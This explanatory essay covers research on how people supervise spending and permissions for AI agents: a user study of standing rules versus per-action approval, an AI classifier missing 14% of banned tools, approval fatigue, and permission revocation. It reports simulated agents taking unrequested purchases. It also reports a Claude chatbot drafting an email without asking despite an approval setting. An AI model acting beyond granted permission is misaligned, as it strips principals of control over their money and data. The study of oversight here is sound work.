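A wallet can enforce only the limits that someone has set, and people may not want to set them in advance. Yan tested this with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent as it took 18 actions during a day of emails and travel. Seven actions went beyond what the participant had asked for, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

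One group of participants approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set standing rules at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of permission requests |
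|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 18.0 |
| AI model reviewed actions first | 54% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules | 40% | 10.9 |

The standing rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed the decision, and people usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 35 people in the group, 31 chose "ask" for spending money. Of those 31, 19 approved the travel insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass.

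Cautious people dropping out by choosing "never" does not fully explain those approvals. If the four people who did not see the request had seen and refused it, 54% of the 35 would still have approved the insurance, compared with 35% of the group asked to approve every action. Having rules in place may have made people feel protected and therefore less careful, but Yan did not isolate the cause. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group separately, after the initial random assignment.

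The result suggests that vague standing rules are risky, but it is not evidence against spending caps, because participants could not set a maximum price, a total budget or an end date. No real money was at stake either. A useful follow-up would let one group write "up to $10 without asking, never more than $50 a day" and test whether that group approved fewer extras than people who could choose only "ask".

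The study also shows why AI is a poor final check on such rules. Yan built a separate system in which a model sorted an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When a simulated user banned a category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. A wallet that enforces a payment cap avoids this problem because it can compare two numbers without interpreting what a tool does.

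People may also grow less careful the more often an agent asks for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who used AI agents, followed by a survey of 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent's work depended partly on trust, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The paper advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. These are technical users whose agents edit files and run commands, so shoppers may behave differently, but someone who approves a dozen grocery orders could also tire of checking them.

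An agent should not turn repeated approvals into a lasting permission without asking. Five approvals of dog food might mean the principal wants a standing order, or that they have stopped reading the requests. After the fifth order, the agent could propose a limited mandate, showing the price, frequency and end date, and continue to request approval for each order if the principal declines.

Permissions are often harder to withdraw than to give. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of those six allowed changes only between sessions, which is little help during a long task.

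They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and found that most let users change permissions over time. But users could not withdraw Anthropic's Claude Cowork's access to a folder during a session, and a reopened session kept that access. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. Neither case involved spending, and the companies may have changed the products since, but a payment permission that worked this way would be much more worrying.

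Some of this risk disappears if an agent's authority ends with its task. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a setting under which the agent loses its access, connections and scheduled jobs when it finishes what the user asked for. It would need a new invitation to act again. This would suit a one-off purchase, such as a kettle, but it would not cancel a membership the agent had already joined.

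An agent needs some lasting authority to pay for a recurring order, but less than it may seem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's lasting memory from its lasting permission to act, and treats the permission as a different kind of risk. An agent can remember the dog food brand, bag size and delivery address for years, even if its authority to spend expires after six orders. The principal can then renew the order with one tap, without explaining it again.
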